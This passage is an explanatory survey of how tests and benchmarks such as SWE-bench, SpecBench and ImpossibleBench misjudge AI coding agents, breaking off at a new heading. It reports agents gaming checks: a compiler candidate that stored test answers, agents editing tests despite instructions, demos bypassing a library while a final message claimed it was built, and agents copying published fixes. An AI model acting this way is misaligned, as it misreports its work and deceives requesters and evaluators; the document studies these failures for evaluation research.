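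A developer who writes tests for a pull request already has a fix and wants to know whether it works. The tests may therefore depend on details of that fix, such as the name of a new function, and reject other equally good solutions. They may also miss mistakes that the developer didn't make. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task is to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can only hold text. The developer's fix converts the password to text first. But the test only tries the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches by agents passed without the conversion. Those patches would fail if the password were stored as a number.

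### Would maintainers merge the patches?

In a study METR published in March 2026, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified. Most of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, without knowing which patches were which. They accepted 68% of the human patches.

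METR used that 68% as a baseline, dividing each model's merge rate by it. For example, a model whose patches maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than their merge rates before this adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and wrote a mergeable patch on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

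The adjusted gap seems the fairer measure of what the tests missed, since these reviewers also rejected nearly a third of the human work. The gap varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. It wasn't mainly due to missing finishing touches, since the unadjusted gap was still 23.8 points when METR also counted patches that were more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

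The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't resolve the issue, broke other code, or worked but was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional passing patches had poor code quality, so the merge rate barely rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than Anthropic's models.

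Each agent in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the problems. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents are unable to write mergeable code. It also doesn't claim that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the size of the gap may be quite different now. Merge rates seemed to rise more slowly than test scores, but this result was weak and mostly disappeared when METR included only the models that were the best available at their release.

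### Four ways to break a task

METR mostly looked for false passes. OpenAI, in its audits of two benchmarks, found mainly false fails.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 82 (59.4%), or about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The benchmark's true share may be higher, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. But those tasks probably contain fewer unfair tests, since tests that reject good solutions make a task look hard, and such a task would tend to end up among the 138. The audit would have missed most tests that are too lenient, because they make a task look easy.

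OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, whose makers had tried to prevent tests from rejecting valid solutions. People added a list of requirements to each issue and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests would call (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions, but some of it may have occurred because the agents lost requirements that helped them work out what to build.

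The additions weren't enough. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation because it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how OpenAI checked them. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 (34.1%).

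It sorts the flaws into four kinds:

- *Overly strict tests* require details that the description doesn't mention. One SWE-bench Verified task asks pylint, a code checker, to show type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a patch that gives this function another name fails before any test has run.
- *Underspecified prompts* leave out behaviour that the tests check. A developer of the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues with one function in a single pull request. The Verified task describes one of the issues, but the tests cover all three.
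- *Low-coverage tests* check too little of the requested behaviour, so incomplete patches can pass. Django's password test has this flaw.
- *Misleading prompts* contradict the tests. In a SWE-Bench Pro task from Open Library, a website that catalogues books, the description shows one space at the start of a line and the hidden test expects two. An agent that follows the description fails.

Low-coverage tests cause false passes, while the other three flaws mostly cause false fails.

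### Were the failed patches really bad?

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that had failed the tests. This looks doubtful if at least 16% of the tasks have unfair tests. METR had some evidence for it, though. Its maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Epoch AI had also earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of Verified tasks were flawed.

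The OpenAI and METR figures count different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a good patch, and METR counted failed patches that a maintainer would have merged. An agent's patch for a task with such tests may still be wrong, and even if it works, a maintainer may reject it for its style. The maintainers would have merged only about four in ten of the patches that passed the tests.

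METR's check was also too small to rule out a large effect from unfair tests. The sample wasn't random, and even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. At that rate, maintainers would have merged enough of the failed patches to cut the adjusted gap from 24 points to about 12. Unfair tests could therefore considerably inflate METR's gap, but they probably don't explain all of it.

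### How can a model pass 80% of a benchmark that is 30% broken?

According to OpenAI, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The 80.3% matches the score that R&D World (2026) lists for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%.

Tasks with low-coverage tests are easier to pass, which explains part of the score, but there are too few of them to explain all of it.

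| Public tasks, of 731 | Agents' audit | Engineers' audit |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | 200 | 249 |
| Broken mainly by low-coverage tests | 30 | 69 |
| Broken mainly in other ways | 170 | 180 |
| All remaining tasks | 561 | 551 |
| Passed, at a score of 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
| Fewest passes on tasks broken in other ways | 26 | 36 |

Even if Mythos 5 passed every sound task and every task with low coverage, it must also have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks whose flaws should have made them hard to pass fairly. On SWE-bench Verified, Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, so it must have passed at least 59 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI had described as extremely difficult or impossible.

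Some of these passes may be good guesses, because the surrounding code often suggests the name that an overly strict test requires. Other passes probably come from memory, because the projects and their fixes are public and models have trained on them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't clearly specified in the description. The model's reasoning referred to Django adding this parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI found less memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro, but some agents copied the known fix from a project's history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

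Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI and Anthropic have added footnotes about memorisation to their scores. Ganhotra adds that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't work out how much of a model's score comes from broken tasks. A pass on a task with unfair tests is poor evidence that an agent can work from a request, because the agent had to guess or remember something the request left out.

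### Behaviour that better tests could catch

Better tests could have caught many of the false passes. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 strengthen the tests for SWE-bench Verified. The model first wrote tests to cover code that the existing tests never ran around the official fix. It then wrote faulty patches that could pass the tests, along with new tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected about 20% of the passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents (2,184 of 11,041). The top agent dropped to fifth place, with its score falling from 78.8% to 62.2%.

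Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a similar omission in another Django task. The task changes the output of `escape()`, a function that makes text safe to display on a web page. A second function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses into links and must handle the new output. The developer's test checks only `escape()`, so a patch that fails to update `urlize()` still passes.

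Stronger tests can also fail correct patches. In 53 of the 500 tasks, GPT-5's tests required details specific to the official fix, and Yu and colleagues had to correct them. Reviewers may miss other such requirements. *SWE-Proof* reports a similar audit that overturned 26.8% of passing patches. The audit accepted a new test if the official fix passed it and the agent's patch failed it. This treats the official fix as the standard for correct behavior, even where the fix does something nobody asked for.

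*PatchDiff*, an audit described in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), compared 877 passing patches with the official fixes on generated inputs and flagged 260 for suspicious differences in behaviour. Reviewers sampled 77 of the flagged patches and judged 22 to be wrong and four to be right. They couldn't decide about the other 51, so in two thirds of the sample it wasn't clear what the software should do. More tests can't resolve such cases until someone decides which behaviour they want.

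### What tests capture badly

Other reasons for rejecting a patch have little to do with behaviour. METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study than the maintainers' review, used 18 tasks that required much larger changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches and found none that a project could merge without further work.

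| Problem | Patches that passed the tests, of 4 |
|---|---|
| Too few tests of its own | 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 3 |
| Formatting or type errors | 3 |
| Other code quality problems | 2 |
| Incorrect core behaviour | 1 |

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four patches. Four patches by an early-2025 model can't show how common these problems are today, but they show how varied the problems can be. Ordinary tools can detect the formatting errors and measure how much of the new code the agent's tests run. Documentation is harder to check, because a script can confirm that it exists but not that it would help a reader.

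Readability, fit with the codebase and scope are hard to test because a team has to foresee a mistake to write a check for it. Suppose an agent fixes a bug by writing its own date parser in a project that already has one, and also tidies up three unrelated files. Every test may pass, but the maintainers now have two parsers to look after and a larger change to review. The team could forbid edits outside a certain folder, but a fixed rule like this would sometimes block a sensible change.

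Written grading criteria can cover more of what people want than tests do. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers each set tasks from projects they maintain and wrote criteria for whether they would merge the result. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Some criteria concern design, such as reusing the project's existing code. Others concern thoroughness, such as fixing a bug both where the prompt reports it and where it also occurs in similar code nearby. A test could easily check the fix in the nearby code once somebody had noticed that it was needed.

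The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. These scores can't be compared with METR's figures, because they aren't merge rates and the tasks are large and deliberately hard. Cognition sells a coding agent, which gives it a commercial interest in the subject, although its own SWE-2 model scored only 23.9%. Even so, the results suggest that recent models still have trouble with requirements that a maintainer would expect them to infer.

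Writing such criteria takes a lot of work. The developers spent more than 40 hours on each task, and in 80% of the tasks the final reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged. Cognition says its reviews often found subtle edge cases in the original code, including a security vulnerability that it reported to the project's maintainers.

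## How do agents overfit to the tests they can see?

Agents can't see the grading tests in SWE-bench, so they can't adjust their patches to them. In everyday work, an agent can usually run the tests, and it keeps editing until they pass. Its code may then fit those tests better than it fits the requirement behind them. This is called overfitting, a term from machine learning for when a model does well on the examples it learned from but badly on new ones. The median function that stored two lists and their answers was an extreme case, and overfitting can be much harder to spot in larger programs.

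### SpecBench's two sets of tests

Zhao and colleagues designed SpecBench to measure the problem. Each of its 30 tasks asks an agent to build a complete system. The smallest is a JSON parser, which takes about 1,500 lines in the reference version, and the largest is an operating system kernel of 110,000 lines. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests that each check one feature. The held-out tests combine those features as a real user would, and aim to require nothing beyond the specification. If a program $p$ passes a share $V(p)$ of the visible tests and $H(p)$ of the held-out tests, then

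$$\text{gap}(p) = V(p) - H(p)$$

Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking because an agent that had implemented the specification should pass both sets. But a bad program can also have a small gap. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, and some attempts at the C compiler task had no gap because they didn't work at all.

Zhao and colleagues did about 2,000 runs with Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that works with many models. The leading agents passed nearly all of the visible tests but still had gaps.

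### Four features in one query

On the SQL database task, one program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. To see how this can happen, suppose that a database has two tables. `employees` has the columns `name`, `salary` and `dept`, and `departments` has the columns `id` and `city`. The visible tests might run these queries:

```sql
SELECT name FROM employees;

SELECT name, city FROM employees JOIN departments ON dept = id;

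SELECT dept, AVG(salary) FROM employees GROUP BY dept;

SELECT dept, AVG(salary) FROM employees GROUP BY dept
HAVING AVG(salary) > 50000;
```

`SELECT` picks columns, `JOIN` matches each employee with a department, `GROUP BY` calculates one average per department, and `HAVING` keeps only the departments with an average above 50,000. An agent can write a separate piece of code, or handler, for each of these, and every handler can pass its test. A held-out test then uses all four together:

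```sql
SELECT city, AVG(salary)
FROM employees JOIN departments ON dept = id
GROUP BY city
HAVING AVG(salary) > 50000;
```

The `JOIN` handler correctly produces rows that contain both a salary and a city. The `GROUP BY` handler then looks for `city` among the columns of `employees`, because in the visible tests the grouping column always belonged to the table listed right after `FROM`. It finds no such column, so the query fails before `HAVING` runs.

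A better design has every handler read and update a shared record of which columns exist at each stage of the query and what the program has calculated so far. Tests of single features don't require this record, so an agent that fixes failing tests one at a time may never create it. Adding it later means rewriting most of the handlers. Zhao and colleagues call this kind of failure feature isolation. It was the most common kind they found, and they don't consider it deliberate.

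The percentages for this task are coarse because it has only 11 held-out tests. Each test counts for about nine percentage points, so 35% is about four passes.

### A compiler that stored the answers

A program for the C compiler task failed in a much cruder way. Codex was working under AIDE, a search program by some of the same researchers. AIDE has the agent write, repair and improve several candidate programs, then selects the one with the highest visible score.

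One candidate contained no compiler. Codex had used GCC to find out what each visible test program should print, and had stored the answers in a table of 2,900 lines. When this candidate receives a C program, it computes a hash of the text (a short code that identifies it), looks up the hash in the table, and produces a program that prints the stored answer. Adding a blank line to a visible test program would probably have exposed the trick.

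| Candidate | Lines of code | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 7,900 | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Stored answers | 2,900 | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

Earlier in the same run, AIDE had produced the genuine compiler, which anyone who wanted to compile C programs would have kept. AIDE discarded it in favour of the stored answers because it compares candidates only by their visible scores.

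### Program size, model strength and longer searches

Large gaps were more common in large programs. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size, or about 50 points between the smallest and largest tasks. This trend describes the worst runs, and code size explains only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$). The larger tasks also differ in other ways. For example, seven of the nine smallest tasks use Python, while none of the nine largest do.

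Weaker models passed about as many visible tests as stronger models but far fewer held-out ones, so the visible scores made the models look more alike than they were.

Searching for longer didn't reliably help. Zhao and colleagues compared AIDE with two simpler methods, one that keeps revising a single program and one that always continues from the best version so far. The choice of method affected the gap less than the choice of model did. They concluded that more searching helps when the visible tests resemble real use. Otherwise, it can preserve or widen the gap, as it did in their earlier experiments on GPU code.

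### Showing the agent more

If tests of single features lead to isolated handlers, one possible remedy is to let the agent see some tests that combine features. Zhao and colleagues tried this with two sets of additional tests, one of them about as hard as the held-out tests. On the SQL task, the combined tests cut the gap from 35 points to 9, a difference of about three held-out tests. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others.

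They suggest that the SQL agent could connect its features but needed a failing test to show that it should, while the compiler agent struggled to satisfy the larger set of tests because they required conflicting changes to closely connected code. This is plausible, but changes in the gap between visible and held-out scores are weak evidence for it. Harder visible tests can lower the visible score, which narrows the gap even if the program is no better. The held-out score measures more directly whether the extra tests helped.

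Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, varied the number of visible examples instead. In their tasks, a coding agent builds or improves another AI agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs or turns documents into slides. A language model grades the result from 0 to 100 against a list of criteria. Three attempts in each condition gave these average scores on held-out cases:

| Visible examples | PDF translation | Slides |
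|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Two | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| Four | 33.2 | 15.2 |

The first two examples helped a lot, but adding two more did not help further. The scores varied widely between attempts, so the lower score for slides may be due to chance.

In the main experiment, coding agents built ten kinds of AI agent from scratch, with two visible examples of each. Eleven attempts finished with at least 90 on the visible examples but averaged only 9.9 on the held-out cases. One of these, a database analyst built by Qwen3.6, recognised its two example requests by phrases such as "recognized net sales" and ran queries written specially for them. It scored 96 on the examples and failed all six held-out cases, stopping after a hundredth of a second in five of them because it didn't recognise the request.

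These gaps are larger than most of SpecBench's partly because Wang and colleagues' held-out cases cover parts of the written requirement that neither example demonstrates. An agent could have read about those parts, but it had no example to try them on.

### Do newer models still have gaps?

SpecBench's main agents used GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. In November 2026, *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues) reported results for 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark has 26 long engineering tasks, eight of them in software. It gives agents some cases to work with, then scores their work on hidden ones. For 21 of the tasks, Cole and colleagues could apply the same scoring rule to both sets.

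On average, the models scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the provided ones, and the gap on the software tasks was 20 points. Fable 5.2, the best model overall, had a gap of 14.5 points. Of 896 attempts at the software tasks, 134 (about one in seven) passed every check on the provided cases but scored zero on the hidden ones.

The gap averaged about 11 points on tasks whose provided and hidden cases were of the same kind, and about 24 where they differed by design. But similar cases didn't always prevent overfitting. In one task, agents have to speed up MicroPython, a small version of the Python interpreter. The hidden programs resemble the practice programs, yet the average gap was 25 points. GPT-6.1 Sol added shortcuts for individual practice programs instead of making the interpreter faster, and measured its progress only on those programs.

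Telling agents to check their work more carefully didn't help. In an experiment on two of the tasks, agents that had already finished got another hour. Some were told to test every change on the provided cases and to keep the original if nothing did better. These agents kept the original more often than the others did, but they scored no higher on the hidden tests. The extra checks used the same cases as before, so agents could learn little from them about new cases.

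Visible scores were still useful for choosing between attempts. Picking the attempt with the best visible score out of eight, instead of one at random, raised the hidden score by 6.4 points. This was about half the gain a perfect choice would have brought, though only a third on software tasks. AIDE's choice of the stored answers was therefore an unusually bad result for this method.

Cole and colleagues rejected tasks on which leading models already did well, so gaps on routine work may be smaller.

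### Overfitting or unfinished work?

Zhao and colleagues also read a selection of the programs and found few deliberate exploits but many isolated features and missed edge cases. In OWE-Bench, too, only 38 of 2,912 attempts (1.3%) involved an exploit. One could therefore reasonably object that most gaps come from incomplete engineering. An agent that isn't capable enough to finish a large program will have a gap even if it never tried to tailor its code to the tests.

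Tests that combine features are also harder to pass, so a program can score lower on them without any overfitting. Suppose that each feature of a program works 90% of the time, independently of the others. The program will pass about 90% of the tests that use one feature, but only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ of those that use four, a gap of 24 points.

Programs can also pass one set of tests and fail another when nobody has fitted them to either. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) ran patches from one system against tests generated by another, before any attempt to revise the patches using those tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated tests, but 50 of these (21.8%) failed the benchmark's own tests. With GPT-4o, 33.0% of the patches that passed the generated tests failed the benchmark's. The paper calls these cases overfitting, but notes that either weak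 tests or weak patches can cause them.

Cole and colleagues state that a gap by itself "is not evidence of overfitting". For one task, designing concrete buildings, they compared the agents' gap with that of the best known designs. The agents' gap was about 11 points larger, and about half of this excess was related to building size, which matters more in the hidden cases. Such a comparison removes some of the effect of harder cases. It is less useful for SpecBench, where a correct program passes every test, however hard, and so has a gap of zero.

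The objection is a good reason not to call every gap reward hacking. Most of SpecBench's gaps look like unfinished work that the visible tests didn't catch. But the result is much the same for the requester, who sees the tests pass on an unfinished program.

Some programs got worse on new inputs as their visible scores rose, which incomplete engineering also doesn't explain. The C compiler went from passing 43% of the held-out tests to passing none. Wang and colleagues describe a milder example, in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to improve an existing AI agent that does tasks such as summarising meetings. The model wrote instructions for the kinds of task it could see and had the agent choose among them by keyword. The agent's score rose by 59.4 points on the visible tasks and fell by 15.1 points on the held-out ones.

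The most direct way to find out how visible tests affect an agent's work is to give the same task to agents with and without them.

### The right behaviour in the wrong place

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied this at Microsoft with GitHub's Copilot agent. The agent had to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components, in the Angular web framework instead of React. Users can sort the table, select rows, resize columns and move around with the arrow keys. The request was for a reusable library that other programmers could import into their own applications, and explicitly ruled out "monolithic demos".

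A suite of 222 tests operated the finished table in a browser. The React original passes all of them, so a faithful copy would too. The experiment had three conditions:

- **No tests.** The agent had to decide for itself how to verify its work.
- **Tests with a warning.** The agent could run the tests and see each one's name and result, but not its code. The instructions called the tests "a development aid, not as the goal".
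- **Tests without the warning.** The agent had the same access, and the instructions told it to stop once the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each attempted the task three times in every condition, for a total of 18 runs.

| Condition | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs with an unused or missing part of the library |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 148 to 189 | 0 of 6 |
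| Tests with a warning | 221 or 222 in five runs, 161 in one | 2 of 6 |
| Tests without the warning | 221 or 222 | 5 of 6 |

Without the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries, in which 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours were missing or wrong. They checked their work with unit tests, which didn't operate the table as a user would. One agent considered testing in a browser but decided that its unit tests were enough.

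With the tests, the scores were almost perfect, except in one run where GPT-5.5 never ran them. But a library of interface components doesn't display anything until an application uses it, so the tests needed a demo application. The agent wrote this demo as well, and could put the table's behaviour in either place. In simplified form, the demo's code for sorting could be one of these:

```javascript
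// The demo uses the library
onHeaderClick(column) {
  this.rows = library.sortRows(this.rows, column);
}

// The demo does the sorting itself
onHeaderClick(column) {
  this.rows = [...this.rows].sort((a, b) => compare(a[column], b[column]));
}
```

Both versions look the same in a browser and pass the same tests, but with the second version, the library's own sorting function may be broken or missing.

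Ma and colleagues examined the code for selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation in each run. In seven of the 12 runs with access to the tests, at least one of these four parts was missing from the library or unused by the demo. Of the 48 parts across those 12 runs, 12 were unused and eight were missing. One GPT-5.5 run wrote a single file of 1,758 lines instead of a library, but its final message listed sorting, selection and resizing among the reusable pieces it had built. In another run, GPT-5.5 had planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

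### Switching off the library

Reading the code can be misleading, so Ma and colleagues also checked whether the demos depended on the libraries. They replaced a central library function with a no-op, a version that does nothing, and reran the relevant tests. If the demo uses that function, some tests should fail.

For example, one Claude run and one GPT-5.5 run both passed all 29 resizing tests. When Ma and colleagues switched off the library's resizing function, the Claude run passed only 17, while the GPT-5.5 run still passed all 29. Switching off any of the 12 unused parts likewise caused no test failures. As a control, they switched off three parts that the demos did use, and each time 7 to 15 tests failed.

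The check shows that the tests did not cover the unused parts, but a programmer who imported one of the libraries might still find that it worked well. Testing the unused parts would require connecting them to a new demo, and Ma and colleagues scored these runs only with the agents' own demos.

### Did the warning help?

The warning may have helped Claude, which used the library for all four parts in all three runs with the warning and in one of three without it. GPT-5.5 left parts unused in both warned runs in which it ran the tests, and had unused or missing parts in all three runs without the warning.

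With so few runs, the overall difference between two in six and five in six is weak evidence, because chance would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time even if the warning had no effect. The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways. Those without the warning made passing the tests part of the condition for stopping, and told the agent to use the names of failing tests to decide what to fix.

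The comparison with the no-test condition also has a complication. The agents in that condition had no test suite that required a demo, so Ma and colleagues wrote demos to score their libraries. These demos called the libraries by design, so no part could count as unused. A part could still be missing, and one of the six libraries had no code of its own for arrow-key navigation, though this gap isn't counted in the table of results.

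Access to the tests also had clear benefits. Four of Claude's six runs with the tests passed all 222 and used the library for all four parts. Without the tests, Claude's libraries passed between 165 and 189. The better results took 65 to 221 minutes, compared with 17 to 27 without the tests. Claude also skipped some work that the tests didn't check. All three libraries it built without the tests included a packaging file for publication and unit tests Claude had written, but none of the six built with access to the tests had either.

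Ma and colleagues say they wanted to show that this failure exists, and they leave open how common it is. They studied one task, one product and two models, so the seven runs in 12 shouldn't be taken as a general rate.

Wang and colleagues found a related problem in a more varied set of tasks, where coding agents added features to existing AI agents. In 28 of the 33 attempts that delivered anything, some of the new features were missing, never called or only partly implemented. In one case, the new code made 53 calls to the product it was part of, and the product rejected them all. Unlike the data table's behaviour, these features often didn't work for the user either.

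### How the two failures differ

SpecBench's isolated handlers and the unused libraries are both false passes, but a requester needs different checks to find them.

| | Code that doesn't generalise | Correct behaviour in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| Example | SQL features that fail when combined | A demo that sorts the table without the library |
| New inputs | Often fail | Usually work |
| More tests through the same demo | Can reveal it, if they cover new cases | Can't reveal it |
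| A better check | Held-out tests that combine features | A new application that imports the library |

The median function can fail in both ways. Suppose the requester asks for a function called `median` in a file called `stats.py`, along with a script that prints a report. If the function just stores the answers to the visible tests, testing it on a new list will reveal the problem. If the agent instead calculates the median correctly inside the report script and leaves `stats.py` empty, the report will be right for every list, and the requester will discover the problem only when they try to use the function somewhere else.

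Ma and colleagues argue that their agents were neither cheating nor reward hacking in the usual sense. The tests were correct, the agents couldn't read them, and everything the tests checked worked. They also write that there was "no false target to overfit". This is true of the table's behaviour, since a correct library would pass every test. But the agents were asked for a library, and they could pass the tests without writing one. In that sense they did overfit, even though their code would probably have done well on held-out tests of the same kind.

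The requester could prevent this by writing the demo and having it import the agent's library, but the specification would then have to name the functions the demo calls. Ma and colleagues specified the names of the visible components but left the design of the code behind them to the agent. A demo that relied on particular names in that code would have failed on good libraries that used other names. Some of SWE-bench's tests reject valid patches for the same reason.

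## When do agents cheat on tests, and does training cause it?

The agents that rebuilt the data table sometimes put working code in the wrong place. Other agents pass the tests without solving the task, by changing the tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs and treats them specially, or fetching an already published fix. The "compiler" that stored its answers is an extreme example of special-casing. Such exploits were rare in OWE-Bench, but other studies report rates as high as 76%. Much of the difference comes from the tasks, the instructions and the files that agents could access.

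### Tests that contradict the request

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tasks that cannot be solved honestly, so nobody has to read the code to tell a shortcut from a mistake. It takes tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and uses Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests so that they contradict the written request. For the median function, an altered test might be `median([3, 1, 2]) == 3`. The requester would not accept any program that passes this test, so $T$ and $I$ do not overlap and every pass is a false pass.

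In the "one-off" version of each task, a single expected value is wrong. The "conflicting" version keeps the original check and adds another that contradicts it. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues confirmed that neither the official fix nor the untouched code passed the altered tests. This left 349 SWE-bench tasks, in addition to 103 contest problems. Agents could submit up to ten times. They could read and edit the tests, but their instructions were not to edit them, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the request.

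GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. It passed 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, while Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. When Claude models cheated on these tasks, they mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including special-casing.

Some of these passes may be less bad than they sound. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) point out in *EvilGenie* that many of the agents corrected a test that was wrong, which is arguably desirable even though the instructions forbade it. The requester loses little if the agent corrects the test and explains the change, but changing the code to match the wrong value introduces a new bug.

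### Instructions and permission to stop

Zhong and colleagues also varied the agent's instructions. The loosest were to follow the specification and pass all the tests. The strictest were to stop and explain any flawed test rather than shape the code around it. The wording made no significant difference to scores on the original contest problems, but it sometimes made a very large difference on the conflicting tasks.

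| Change | Conflicting tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Contest problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| | Contest problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Permission to stop | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The last two rows suggest why strict instructions had so little effect on SWE-bench. The agent was told to stop at a flawed test, but the surrounding program kept reporting failures and requiring another attempt. When Zhong and colleagues let the agent end the task by flagging it for a person, the two OpenAI models usually stopped cheating, but the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. It also slightly lowered scores on the original tasks, presumably because agents sometimes gave up on work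 they could have finished.

Repeated feedback has a similar trade-off. Across all the models, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%. A team that has an agent work until every test passes should therefore give it a way to report that a test is wrong.

### Restricting access

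Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored most of the lost performance. Read-only access worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it can't prevent agents from special-casing the tests.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured how access affected cheating on tasks that agents could complete honestly, such as analysing logs or making a program faster. Thaman used a grader outside the agent's environment to recompute the results and a set of rules to search the agent's logs for shortcuts. In the ordinary setup, 13 models took a shortcut in 6.5% of cases on average. When Thaman protected the grading files, limited what agents could read and verified each step, the rate fell to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (from 83.2% to 82.8%). Closing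 off shortcuts therefore seems to have very little effect on the success rate when a task has an honest solution.

The two benchmarks show opposite relationships between task difficulty and cheating, but difficulty made different things harder in each. Every model in Thaman's study cheated more on harder versions of the tasks, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate rose from 0% to 1.8%. The added difficulty made honest work harder and left the shortcut as easy as before. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on tasks that had been easier in their original form. Their altered tasks had no honest solution, and an agent still had to understand the code to cheat, so difficulty could only make cheating harder.

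### Looking up the answer

An agent with internet access may find the published fix for a benchmark task. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. An auditing agent read the records of 731 runs on SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, Max. The auditing agent judged whether Claude had worked out the fix or retrieved it in each run, without knowing whether the run had passed. In 63% of the successful runs, Claude had retrieved the fix, mostly from the public web and sometimes from the project's stored history.

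Cursor then removed the history and blocked the internet, except for downloads of software packages. The score of Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a point. These drops are firmer evidence than the auditor's verdicts, since they don't depend on a model's judgement. But the agents also lost access to ordinary documentation, which may explain part of the drops.

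Opus also seems to have often looked up answers it didn't need. Retrieved fixes account for about 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%), yet the score fell by only 14 points. If the runs without a retrieved fix were unaffected, Opus could have solved about three quarters of the tasks with retrieved fixes by itself.

Whether looking up the official fix counts as cheating depends on the task's purpose. A developer with a bug in an open-source library would probably be pleased if an agent found the fix. On a benchmark, looking it up makes the score useless as a measure of whether the agent can fix a new bug, and it gives agents another way to pass tasks whose tests reject fair solutions. Jain also notes that attempts to cheat became more common when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

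### Judges and held-out tests

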